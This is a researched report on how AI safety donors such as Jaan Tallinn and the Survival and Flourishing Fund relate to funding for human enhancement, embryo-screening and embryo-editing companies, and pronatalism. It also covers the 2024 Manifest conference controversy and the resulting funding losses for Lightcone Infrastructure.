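The Pronatalist.org and Ovelle grants came out of general competitions, but in 2026 SFF's organisers chose enhancement as a theme before seeing the applications. They planned separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare, and "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment", with $2–4 million for each.

| Part of the 2026 programme | Planned funding |
|---|---|
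| Main Track | $10–20 million |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million |
| Climate change | $2–4 million |
| Animal welfare | $2–4 million |
| Human self-enhancement and empowerment | $2–4 million |
| Total | $20–40 million |

Enhancement gets a tenth of the total at both ends of the range. Its share would be 18 percent (4/22) if its round were at the top of its budget and everything else at the bottom, and about 5 percent (2/38) if the reverse were true.

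The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) understands enhancement very broadly. Its announcement begins with clothing, wheels, antibiotics, paper and eyeglasses, which let people improve "their own bodies and minds at will". SFF asks for technical research on new technologies of this kind and philosophical research on how people should use them. Its *SFF Supplemental Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment Application* gives cognitive, emotional, physical and social enhancement as examples. Neither document mentions embryo selection, germline editing or birth rates.

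Read literally, "self-enhancement" would exclude all three, because an embryo does not choose its own genes. Brain implants for adults fit the term much better. But SFF also sought evaluators who knew about embryonic stem cells, mRNA treatments, brain–computer interfaces and brain preservation. A company like Ovelle could probably argue that it qualifies, and SFF accepts applications from businesses as well as charities.

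SFF's stated motive comes from AI safety. It warns that AI could replace the human species, and describes enhancement, especially of intelligence, as "an alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI". SFF hopes enhanced people could compete with capable machines in the economy, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to solve alignment during a long halt to AI development. Embryo selection would be too slow for SFF's purpose, but a technology that worked on adults might be fast enough.

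Some of the rules address the common fear that only the rich would benefit from enhancement. The application form asks how each project will distribute its benefits fairly, and suggests consulting disability advocates or setting quotas to reach particular communities. By default, recipients must also release their intellectual property as open source. These rules would do little to satisfy people who object to any ranking of embryos.

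The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) promised to recruit recommenders with expertise in enhancement, but its announcement does not name them. Scott Alexander, who looks forward to genetic enhancement, has advised the fund on other rounds. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists him on the Main Track. In a post on the *Jaan Tallinn* page of an unofficial archive of his blog, he said he would help evaluate grants again in 2026. The deadline he mentions, 22 April, is for the main round, while applications for the enhancement round closed on 8 July.

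SFF expected to announce the results by the end of November 2026, but no list of recipients was readily available in early December. The recipients matter more than the budget, because several grants for laboratory-grown eggs or embryo editing would be the strongest evidence yet that a major AI safety donor is paying for reproductive enhancement. Grants for brain implants and essays on ethics would add little to critics' case.

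### Tallinn's own priorities

Tallinn's public statements are almost entirely about AI. In April 2026 he gave a long interview on Manifold, the podcast hosted by Hsu, who co-founded the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction. They recorded it at Lighthaven, the venue of the Reproductive Frontiers Summit. They did not discuss embryos or birth rates, although selection for intelligence would have been a natural topic given Hsu's company and Tallinn's funding of Ovelle.

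Tallinn said that his main worry was self-sustaining AI, meaning AI that could maintain and improve its own infrastructure without people. His strategy had moved from supporting a few small research groups to lobbying lawmakers, and then to building public demand for rules. Asked whether society could still stop the race, he said the good news was that it had held back profitable technologies before, and his first example was human cloning. Anthony Aguirre and Malo Bourgon have used similar precedents. Cloning is different from embryo selection, so the example doesn't make Tallinn an opponent of enhancement, but it would be an odd choice for someone whose priority was to free reproductive technology from restrictions.

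He also said that advanced AI was probably "years, not decades" away, though he stressed his uncertainty. On that forecast, Ovelle's work would come too late to help with AI unless governments first agreed to the kind of slowdown Tallinn wants. The grant makes more sense as a small bet on AI taking longer than he expects, or as one recommender's idea that he chose not to block.

SFF's lists may not show all of Tallinn's giving. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reported that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024. SFF expected to distribute about $24 million that year, with $19.86 million from its main round and $4.1 million from a round on secure computer chips. Even if Tallinn paid all of that within the year, more than half of his donations went outside these two rounds. Some or none of that money could have gone to enhancement.

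Tallinn also supports Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and Lighthaven. SFF recommended $1.31 million for Lightcone in 2025. This money helps maintain the site where GeneSmith publishes and the venue where Benson-Tilsen holds his summit. But both are also important meeting places for AI safety researchers, which is Tallinn's stated reason for liking Lighthaven, so counting the whole sum as support for enhancement would be misleading.

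### Whether other funders do the same

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for part of Meyer and colleagues' survey of public attitudes, which is quite different from funding a pronatalist campaign or a company working to grow human eggs.

Even institutions close to Tallinn seem to have no shared position on human enhancement. The Future of Life Institute criticised "altering" humanity in its declaration, while the fund that Tallinn finances invites applications for projects to enhance it.

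So far, the documented philanthropic money for pronatalism and reproductive technology comes from one donor, Tallinn, and the evidence does not support attributing it to AI safety funders in general. An opinion survey and a declaration can't show everything that Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute have funded. It is also unclear what the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants to people working on existential risk, has funded. A search of all three organisations' grant databases for embryo selection, germline editing and birth rates could test whether Tallinn is an exception.

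Tallinn is an unusually important donor, however. A commenter on his overview credited him with "perhaps a majority" of the worthwhile attempts to avert an AI catastrophe. This is one admirer's impression, but if his share of AI safety funding is anywhere near that large, the field depends on him far more than on a typical donor.

His known spending on these projects is a small part of SFF's total. The fund's announcements from 2019 to 2025 add up to about $146 million, including some money from other donors. The grants to Pronatalist.org and Ovelle total $1.149 million, or

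1.149 / 146 ≈ 0.8 percent.

This figure is a minimum because it counts only those two grants, from the second round of 2022 and the 2025 round, and any similar grants in other rounds would raise it. SFF says its 2026 themes are meant for work that may not have found support in earlier rounds, which suggests that there were few such grants.

The amounts have grown, but the shares have not grown steadily:

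| Year | Project | Amount | Share of SFF's total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Pronatalist.org | $482,000 | 2.7% |
| 2025 | Ovelle Bio | $667,000 | 1.9% |
| 2026 | All kinds of human enhancement | $2–4 million planned | About 10% planned |

The three also differ in kind, since Pronatalist.org is a campaign for more births, Ovelle is a fertility company, and the themed round is a budget that could go entirely to adults. Because the round is about a tenth of the 2026 programme, 19 percent of it would have to go to reproductive technology to match Ovelle's share of the 2025 total, and 27 percent to match Pronatalist.org's share in 2022. SFF's interest in human enhancement has clearly increased, but its interest in choosing or editing embryos, or in raising birth rates, will have increased only if the round funds enough projects of that kind.

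## Who invests in embryo-screening and embryo-editing companies

Private investors have put far more money into choosing and editing embryos than charitable donors such as Tallinn have. Orchid, Nucleus and Preventive have together raised about $74 million, more than a hundred times what SFF recommended for Ovelle Bio. Only two of the publicly named investors are known to have given substantial sums to AI safety. Both backed Orchid, which says it does not screen embryos for IQ.

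A widely read figure in Mother Jones, from the market research firm Astute Analytica, put the capital flowing into genetic-optimisation start-ups at $36.5 billion in 2024. That can't be right, because *Silicon Valley sets its sights on building the perfect baby* (Gerut 2025, Fortune) values the entire global IVF industry at $28 billion and puts 2024 investment in women's health and IVF start-ups at $2 billion. The $36.5 billion is probably an estimate of sales in a much wider market.

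### The five companies

| Company | What it sells or plans | Founders | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchid | Genome sequencing of embryos, mainly to avoid disease | Noor Siddiqui | $12 million |
| Nucleus | Ranking of embryos by disease risk and traits, including IQ | Kian Sadeghi | Nearly $32 million |
| Herasight | Ranking of embryos by disease risk and traits, including IQ | Michael Christensen and colleagues | Not public |
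| Preventive | Research on editing embryos to prevent disease | Lucas Harrington | $30 million |
| Manhattan Genomics | Editing embryos to prevent disease; closed at the end of 2025 | Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli | Not public |

Siddiqui started Orchid after her mother went blind from an inherited eye disease. The company sequences nearly all of an embryo's genome, looks for single-gene diseases and calculates polygenic scores for common ones. It also screens for intellectual disabilities and for some mutations that cause autism. When Orchid announced a $4.6 million seed round, it thanked several technology founders, including Brian Armstrong and Fred Ehrsam of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Anne Wojcicki of 23andMe and Jed McCaleb of the payment network Stellar. Femtech Insider later put Orchid's total funding at $12 million and added more names, including the Ethereum co-founder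 Vitalik Buterin, the geneticist George Church and Fidji Simo, who has since joined OpenAI. A profile of Siddiqui by the financial company Mercury also lists Buterin and Armstrong as backers.

Nucleus Genomics has announced three funding rounds totaling $31.5 million, which matches the "nearly $32M" that Sadeghi gave in AlleyWatch's *Nucleus Raises $14M to Transform Genetic Health Testing*. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, led a $3.5 million seed round in 2021. Seven Seven Six, the firm of Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, led a $14 million round announced in 2022. Nucleus announced another $14 million in January 2025 (Axios, 2025).

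Nucleus raised all of this money before it sold any embryo products. In January 2025 its product was a $399 test that estimated adults' risk of more than 800 diseases, and Sadeghi said only that features for "family health" were coming that year. Nucleus launched its embryo service in June. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* gives the service's price as $5,999 and lists intelligence, eye colour and left-handedness among the traits on offer. Some investors may have known of the plan, but Nucleus was publicly a consumer health company when they invested.

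Nucleus has since made bolder claims. It says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Komando's *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (2026) reports a claimed 14-point IQ gap between a couple's embryos. If that gap is between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch, the best embryo would be about seven points above the middle, nearly three times the 2.5-point average gain in the *Cell* paper.

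Herasight also predicts IQ, along with height, longevity and the risk of depression. Citing its own research, the company says that choosing among five embryos can cut the risk of various diseases by 20 to 44 percent. Its staff are also customers. Christensen, who is 6 feet 6 inches tall, wants shorter children, and the chief science officer, Tobias Wolfram, has frozen embryos that he hopes to screen for depression. Herasight's financial backers are not publicly known, which is a large gap in the evidence because it is one of only two companies covered here that sell IQ predictions.

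Harrington, a gene-editing scientist, announced Preventive in October 2025. Preventive's $30 million in funding was the largest known investment in editing embryos to make babies, according to an MIT Technology Review report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Armstrong invested his own money, according to *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026), a Le Monde report.

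Accounts of Sam Altman's role in Preventive differ. The Independent and KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* name both Altman and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, as backers, while Gerut names only Mulherin. Katherine Long, who investigated Preventive for the Wall Street Journal, said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that Altman's family office, which manages his wealth, was behind the company. Piquard describes Mulherin as the investor and Altman as a supporter. These accounts could all be true if the office handles money for both men. None gives the size of the investment.

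Preventive's stated aim is to prevent hereditary disease. The gene-editing scientist Fyodor Urnov objected on KQED that couples rarely need editing for this. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the same gene, each embryo typically has a one-in-four chance of inheriting the disease, so screening can usually find a healthy one. Armstrong's own hopes go well beyond preventing disease. He has imagined a clinic that grows thousands of eggs from a client's skin or blood cells, screens the resulting embryos, edits the favourite and gestates it in an artificial womb. He calls this the "Gattaca stack", after a 1997 film about a society that discriminates by genes.

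Manhattan Genomics disclosed the least about its funding. At its launch, Michigan Public (2025) reported that the company, then called Manhattan Project, would not name its investors or say how much it had raised. It stopped work within months. Biopolitical Times' *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* quotes "co-founder conflict" as a cause and says that Hysolli attributed the break to a Cayman-based entity that Tie had founded. In March 2026 Tie started a successor, Origin Genomics. Its launch statement promises research on severe inherited diseases, supervised by an ethics board, but also names no investors.

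### The investors' records on AI safety

About 30 people appear on the published investor lists for Orchid, Nucleus and Preventive, including a few counted through their firms. The table includes the best known of them and adds Marc Andreessen, whom Mother Jones calls a backer of the industry without naming a company.

| Record on AI safety | Investor | Company | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
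| Funds AI safety | Vitalik Buterin | Orchid | Large gifts to the Future of Life Institute and MIRI |
| Funds AI safety | Jed McCaleb | Orchid | Gifts to MIRI and through SFF; also pays for research on building AGI |
| Builds advanced AI | Sam Altman | Preventive, directly or through Mulherin | Runs OpenAI; signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk |
| Builds advanced AI | Fidji Simo | Orchid | Joined OpenAI after investing |
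| Opposes safety regulation | Brian Armstrong | Orchid and Preventive | Wrote in 2023 that governments should not regulate AI |
| Opposes safety regulation | Peter Thiel | Nucleus, through Founders Fund | Attacks AI safety advocates; gave to MIRI in the past |
| Opposes safety regulation | Marc Andreessen | Not named | Wants faster development and campaigns against AI rules |
| No clear position | Oliver Mulherin | Preventive | No known record |
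| No clear position | Alexis Ohanian | Nucleus, through Seven Seven Six | No known record |
| No clear position | Anne Wojcicki | Orchid | No known record |

About 7 percent of the investors, two of roughly 30, are AI safety donors. Counting Altman for his signature, Thiel for his old gifts and Church for his service on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board would bring the total to five, or about one in six. Either share may be higher than among technology investors generally, few of whom give to AI safety. So the critics may be right that the two interests go together more often than by chance, though AI safety donors are a minority of the investors.

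These are proportions of people, and they can't be converted into proportions of money because the companies don't publish how much each person invested. Neither Tallinn nor Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, is on any of the lists. Either could have invested in Herasight or Manhattan Genomics without anyone outside the companies knowing.

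Buterin is the clearest case of someone who pays for both. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, and he gave MIRI about $4 million the same year. Even if he had supplied all of Orchid's $12 million, that would be

12 / 665 ≈ 1.8 percent

of the gift to the institute. The comparison flatters his commitment to AI safety somewhat, since the coins were a novelty currency whose creators had sent them to him unasked. Still, someone whose main aim was to breed people clever enough to control AI would be unlikely to choose a company that doesn't offer selection for IQ.

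McCaleb is harder to classify because he has helped fund SFF's grants, while his nonprofit, the Astera Institute, researches how to build AGI. Someone who thinks a careful developer should build AGI first could consistently do both, but many people in AI safety would call him an AGI builder.

### Altman, Thiel and Musk

Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month he asked the US Senate for a licensing system for powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before releasing AI would be disastrous. His signature is evidence that he thought the danger was real, but signing required little sacrifice, and he has spent most of his career since 2019 running a company that builds the technology.

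Altman's "The Merge" predicted genetic enhancement but did not endorse it. Mulherin gave Le Monde a more ordinary reason for investing in Preventive: "I care about research that helps people avoid disease."

Mother Jones calls MIRI "Peter Thiel–funded", without saying how much he gave or when. The Thiel Foundation gave about $1.6 million in total, according to MIRI's list of its largest donors. Thiel was supporting the institute by 2006, when it was still called the Singularity Institute, and seems to have stopped around 2015. This was important money for a small research group, but it does not fund MIRI's current campaign, which Thiel opposes. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he argued that the Antichrist would come to power by promising to protect people from technology, and he gave Yudkowsky as an example of such a figure.

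Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, backed Nucleus in 2021, about six years after his gifts to MIRI apparently ended. Thiel has financed both AI safety research and an embryo-screening company, but probably not at the same time, and the firm's other partners may have chosen Nucleus.

Thiel's fellowships are an even weaker link to embryo companies. They now pay young people $200,000 each to leave college and start something. Siddiqui and Tie, both founders of embryo companies, held fellowships, but Tie used hers to co-found Ranomics, a genetics company, roughly a decade before Manhattan Genomics existed. Buterin, one of the largest donors to AI safety, was also a Thiel Fellow.

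Elon Musk has no known investment in any of the five companies, but he encourages people to have children and is reportedly a customer of the industry. The Washington Post reported that he had used Orchid, while Gerut attributes the claim to anonymous sources and applies it to Shivon Zilis, an executive at his company Neuralink and the mother of four of his children. Musk has said he stayed out of genetic optimisation because of "the Hitler problem", but Zilis told his biographer that he "really wants smart people to have kids". He has at least 14 children.

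Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, the same year he helped to found OpenAI. In March 2023 he signed the institute's letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a few months later he announced his own AI company, xAI. He has funded AI safety, built AI and wished for more clever children, which makes him a good example for critics who want one person who combines all three. But his best-documented gift to the field is more than ten years old, and his pronatalism appears to be his own, since none of the safety organisations he has funded is known to share it.

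Andreessen is a poor example for the same critics. In a 2023 manifesto, he listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies of progress, and his firm has helped finance a political campaign against AI regulation. His connection to particular embryo companies is also weak. Orchid prints messages from Sarah Guo of the venture firm Conviction, who says she is an investor, and from Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, who congratulates the company and says only that he is excited.

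### How "Silicon Valley" joins them together

News reports usually describe all these people by where they work or how rich they are. In Gerut's headline, "Silicon Valley" is building the perfect baby. The article covers company founders, billionaire investors and a San Francisco couple who screened their embryos for a mutation that causes deafness, but it doesn't discuss AI safety. Scientific American dismisses Nucleus's claims as "Silicon Valley marketing", although Nucleus is a New York company, as Manhattan Genomics was. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against editing embryos, instead uses the title *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*.

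Of the two best-known investors in Preventive, one is Sam Altman, who heads a company that safety campaigners want to restrain, and the other thinks governments should leave AI alone. "Silicon Valley" is a reasonable shorthand for a culture of venture capital and early adoption, but readers who learn that "Silicon Valley" is paying for designer babies may assume that the AI safety community is among the funders, because many safety researchers live near San Francisco, some worked for the big AI companies, and Altman talks about extinction.

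Which investor a writer names has a similar effect. Komando calls Nucleus "Peter Thiel-backed", while Gerut says it is backed by Ohanian. Both are accurate, and Ohanian's firm led a round four times as large as the one Thiel's Founders Fund led. But readers associate Thiel with MIRI, right-wing politics and the wish to live forever, and Ohanian mostly with Reddit.

Critics have a serious objection to this sorting, because safety organisations and AI companies share donors, staff and assumptions. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI organised, and he became one of their first investors. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and Anthropic while funding research on the dangers of the technology they build. Researchers move between safety nonprofits and AI companies, and several of Anthropic's founders had worked on safety at OpenAI. If the same few hundred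 people finance, staff and advise both groups, critics may reasonably doubt that a table can separate them.

Church, a geneticist, has ties to Ovelle and invested in Orchid, and Hysolli once worked in his laboratory. He also sits on the Future of Life Institute's advisory board, but the institute has complained about people who want to "alter" humanity, so he evidently has not persuaded it of his views.

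The same donor can also fund opposing aims. Tallinn profits if Anthropic succeeds, but he pays lobbyists to slow the whole industry down. Evidence of a donor's influence therefore has to come from what an organisation does. The 15 safety organisations examined earlier do not promote enhancement, although several have taken money from people on both sides of this divide.

The charge of shared assumptions is harder to dismiss. Alexander Thomas, who has written a book on transhumanism, told Mother Jones that "the rejection of limitation" unites the billionaires' interest in AI and in genetics. That describes Armstrong's Gattaca stack well. It fits poorly with campaigns to cap computing power or ban superintelligence, which exist to impose limits. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares better, since they want to limit machines and then make people smarter. They believe that intelligence decides what happens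 to the world, and this belief supports both demands.

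## The Manifest conference of 2024 and the cost to AI safety's reputation

Manifest, a forecasting conference held in Berkeley on 7–9 June 2024, drew AI safety into a public argument about eugenics and race science. It is a festival for people interested in prediction markets, where traders bet on future events. About 600 people attended the 2024 conference, which was the second. Staff of the prediction-market company Manifold organised it and rented the venue, Lighthaven, from Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong.

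On 16 June, Jason Wilson and Ali Winston reported in the Guardian that Manifest had given a platform to people with ties to eugenics and scientific racism. They also reported that Sam Bankman-Fried and other FTX insiders had passed almost $5 million to Lightcone, and that FTX's administrators wanted it back.

### Who was on the list

The Guardian singled out at least five speakers:

- Jonathan Anomaly, the author of "Defending Eugenics".
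- Steve Hsu of Genomic Prediction, who resigned as a vice-president of Michigan State University in 2020 after students accused him of promoting scientific racism.
- Razib Khan, a writer on genetics. The New York Times dropped him as a contributor in 2015, a day after announcing his appointment, when a news site reported that he had written for an anti-immigrant website.
- Brian Chau, who ran a group campaigning for faster AI development and had a record of racist and sexist remarks online.
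- Richard Hanania, a political commentator who once wrote for far-right sites under a pseudonym and has since disowned those articles.

Austin Chen, one of the organisers, published the full list of 57 featured speakers two days later in *Why so many racists at Manifest* (2024). All five are on the list and make up about 9 percent of it.

At least seven of the 57 were known for work on AI safety: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Katja Grace, Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, Rob Miles and Holly Elmore. None of them is among the Guardian's five. Chau was there to argue against the field, in a debate with Elmore over whether to pause AI development or speed it up.

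Five speakers promote enhancement or higher birth rates: Anomaly, Hsu, GeneSmith and the two Collinses. Adding Yudkowsky and Soares, who recommend augmentation, would make seven. Only Anomaly and Hsu are also among the five speakers on the Guardian's list. The other three on that list were controversial for what they had written about race, immigration or women, so the article was mainly about racism. A reader who remembers only that "eugenicists" spoke at Manifest has merged the complaint about those writings with the complaint about enhancement.

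A pseudonymous attendee, in *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), counted eight special guests "under the eugenics/HBD label" (HBD is short for "human biodiversity"). That count also covers LessOnline, a gathering for rationalist bloggers held at Lighthaven the week before, so it can't be divided by 57. It leaves out Hsu, whom the Guardian included.

The same attendee had a good time and found most people friendly, but described a minority who used euphemisms, such as an interest in "demographics", to find out how new acquaintances felt about race. Curtis Yarvin, a writer who opposes democracy, did not attend the conference but held a party at his house for people who did. Another person guessed that more than a tenth of those at Manifest, or over 60 people, were curious about human biodiversity, but warned that such guesses are unreliable and suggested a survey. Anyone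 could buy a ticket, so the organisers were much less responsible for the attendees than for the speakers.

### What the organisers and Lightcone replied

Chen took the blame, saying that he had invited about 40 of some 60 special guests. He had looked for notable people with something interesting to share, which mattered more to him than "that they have no skeletons in their closet". He found some of Hanania's tweets distasteful but valued his longer essays. Hanania had also used and defended prediction markets for years, and Chen argued that a market needs people who disagree enough to bet against each other.

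A couple of months before the event, the organisers discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. Chen worried about "evaporative cooling", in which a few provocative guests put off reasonable ones until mostly provocateurs remain. He responded by also inviting speakers he considered warm and gracious. As far as his account shows, he did not withdraw any invitations for this reason.

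Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, answered that he had rented a building to a paying customer. Manifest's organisers had repeatedly told him that limits on attendance would be very costly for them. He also said he had argued with Chen for a year or two in favour of excluding some people more clearly. He expected to rent Lighthaven on the same principle to teams building more powerful AI, though he condemned almost nobody's actions more than theirs.

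Habryka at first denied that Manifest was a rationalist event. Others pointed out that Lightcone had advertised it alongside LessOnline and a summer camp between the two, and he conceded that outsiders could easily be confused. His reply weakens the claim that Lightcone chose the speakers, but Lightcone is still associated with Manifest because it profited from the event and he thought the event was good enough to subsidise.

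### What the Guardian got wrong

The most serious dispute was about money. The article repeated an allegation from a court complaint by FTX's administrators that FTX had wired two payments of $500,000 as a deposit on the hotel that became Lighthaven. Habryka denied that FTX money had paid for the property. The Guardian corrected the article, which then mentioned his denial in the tenth paragraph. One defender of the newspaper pointed out that journalists may report what a serious law firm alleges in court. That is fair, but few readers know how one-sided such complaints can be.

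The article also wrongly called the crowdfunding site Manifund a prediction market. Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024), written by an attendee, criticized the report's "shabbiness" and described a lecture on calculus, a debate about AI safety and a night market where people traded rare items. A Lightcone employee objected to the description of the venue, an old inn with a fence, as a "walled, surveilled compound".

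None of this affects the list of speakers, which Chen confirmed. Several effective altruists complained that people were using the errors as an excuse to avoid discussing the list. One attempted correction was also doubtful. The pseudonymous attendee wrote that the Collinses "explicitly do not identify as EA", but Malcolm Collins identifies as EA in his EA Forum profile.

### People who stayed away

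The discussion included a direct example of harm to AI safety. A professional forecaster who ran an AI think tank wrote that he would normally be very enthusiastic about Manifest but did not attend because of Hanania and people like him. He wanted to talk about forecasting, not to "balance out" such guests. He also misdescribed one of Hanania's essays, and apologised when others corrected him. Huw, a volunteer at the conference, said he would not have gone if he had known that eugenics and scientific racism were acceptable topics there. He was tired of telling people that he was an effective altruist "but not one of those ones".

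We can't tell from two people how many others stayed away. Chen suspected that effective altruism loses more people in the other direction, because its left-leaning views put off talented newcomers, and Habryka said many conservatives had told him they felt unwelcome at its events. Neither had figures. Respondents to Manifest's feedback form gave an average score of 9.0 out of 10 for whether they would recommend the conference to a friend, but people who had stayed away did not fill in the form.

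### Why Good Ventures withdrew

The largest cost that both critics and defenders mention is the loss of funding from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, announced in 2024 that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It said the decision was due to its leaders' limited time and energy and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

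Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it would stop funding. People in the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures* named work on wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, the moral status of digital minds, the rationalist community, and "gene editing". The person who listed gene editing was describing cuts to animal welfare work and did not know whether the cuts extended to gene editing for people, so the comment is not evidence that Good Ventures had funded germline editing or stopped doing so.

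The dates rule out the simplest story, in which the Guardian exposed Manifest and a donor fled:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | FTX collapses |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants to Good Ventures, makes a final grant for most of Lightcone's work other than LessWrong |
| September 2023 | Hanania attends the first Manifest, also at Lighthaven |
| 7–9 June 2024 | Second Manifest |
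| 14 June 2024 | Open Philanthropy passes on Good Ventures' announcement |
| 16 June 2024 | The Guardian publishes its article |

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, published the news in *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) two days before the article appeared, and by then Good Ventures had already told the grantees immediately affected. The withdrawal from Lightcone had started even earlier. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work outside LessWrong and new projects. According to *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), which announces a podcast interview, Habryka dates Moskovitz's growing concern about reputation to between mid-2023 and early 2024.

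Manifest may still have mattered to Moskovitz, since Hanania had been at the first one. In the discussion after the announcement, Moskovitz criticised the rationalist habit of "decoupling", or judging an idea without regard to who holds it or what else that person believes. He wrote that rationalists "actively" make room for fringe views, even in spaces where they are guests, and called a forum post from the previous week "a frankly stark example". He did not name the post, but one reader was told privately that it was probably one of the posts about Manifest. He also said he no longer wanted to see somebody he loathed on a platform "only to discover I paid for the platform".

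The other reasons Moskovitz gave were unrelated to race or genetics. He worried about retribution for his political work. He was not convinced that money for insects did more good than money for chickens or pigs. He feared that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines rebelling, as in the *Terminator* films. He had also learned that people would blame him for grants several steps removed from him. San Franciscans associated him with a controversial district attorney he had not voted for, because he had once funded a group that later supported the man.

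Moskovitz disliked all this being called a fear of bad publicity. He first agreed with Habryka's summary that reputation was a key consideration, but withdrew his agreement when readers took it to mean only public relations. He was more constrained by energy, attention, stress and political influence than by money. One participant pointed out that nearly all of the past year's bad press about effective altruism had concerned areas that Good Ventures was keeping, above all existential risk from AI, and argued that Moskovitz would have cut those first if he had only wanted to avoid criticism. Moskovitz answered that he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations, in which every reduction helps.

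Most likely, he had several reasons, and rationalists' tolerance of people he considered unacceptable was an important one for cutting off Lightcone in particular. None of his examples concerned embryo selection or birth rates, so his decision is evidence that the association with racism cost rationalists money, but hardly evidence that interest in enhancement did.

Good Ventures did not withdraw from AI safety. Moskovitz wrote that the field deserved more of his attention, and Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its grants in its existing areas. In October 2025 it became willing again to consider work on digital minds and the long-term future, which suggests that limited time really was part of why it had stopped considering those topics.

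### How much Lightcone lost

Habryka described the effect on Lightcone in a fundraising appeal at the end of 2024, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Lightcone's annual spending had fallen from $8 million to $3 million. Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendation to fund Lightcone, and it refused almost any project that involved building the rationalist community, even as a small part of the project. Habryka believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still considered LessWrong well worth funding.

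He also gave a rough breakdown that allows the causes to be separated. Lightcone had depended on three large funders, which he treated as equal:

| Former funder | What changed | Share of old income lost |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | Ended when FTX collapsed | 1/3 |
| Open Philanthropy, with Good Ventures' money | Good Ventures refused further grants | 1/3 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Halved future grants to recover money advanced for Lightcone's settlement with FTX | 1/6 |

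FTX's collapse therefore explains

(1/3 + 1/6) / (5/6) = 60 percent

of the loss, and Good Ventures' decision the other 40 percent. If Moskovitz's dislike of the people whom rationalists gave a platform was half of his reason, it accounts for about 20 percent of Lightcone's loss. That half is a guess, but even if it were his whole reason, FTX would have done more damage. Lightcone returned around half of what FTX had given it and spent another 15 percent of the sum on lawyers, and Habryka spent most of his energy for a year on the case.

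Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records two grants totalling $4.5 million over two years, or $2.25 million a year. That is a reasonable upper estimate of what Lightcone lost annually from this source. It was a large loss for one organisation, but only about a fifteenth of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone recommended in 2025.

Outsiders disagree about the cause. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Rufus Pollock, who founded the Open Knowledge Foundation, guessed that the reputational risk Habryka described meant "FTX fallout". Moskovitz's comments show that FTX was at most part of the cause, though he complained that outsiders saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's [Bankman-Fried's] worldview".

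Other donors replaced some of the money. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023, and Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Buterin and McCaleb had also invested in Orchid, so an association with genetic selection was unlikely to put them off. Habryka argued that donors like them were drawn to the field by the sort of strange questions that Good Ventures was abandoning. Moskovitz thought the movement was becoming "less and less appealing to other funders", though each may be right about different donors.

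Lighthaven's customers did not desert it either. The venue earned $1.8 million in 2024, when Habryka had expected $1 million, and about $3.2 million in 2025. Part of the increase in 2025 was because the site had been closed for some of 2024, but a boycott large enough to matter would still be visible in these figures, and there is no sign of one. The rest of Lightcone's work still depends on donations, and at the end of 2025 Habryka warned that Lightcone would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million.

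### Relations with academic critics

Academics who study AI's present harms were at odds with AI safety well before Manifest. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered it nine days later. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, lists the four as its authors and is among the best-known works in AI ethics.

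They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media. But they accused it of spreading hype about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while ignoring the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulators to demand transparency and hold companies responsible for what they had already built.

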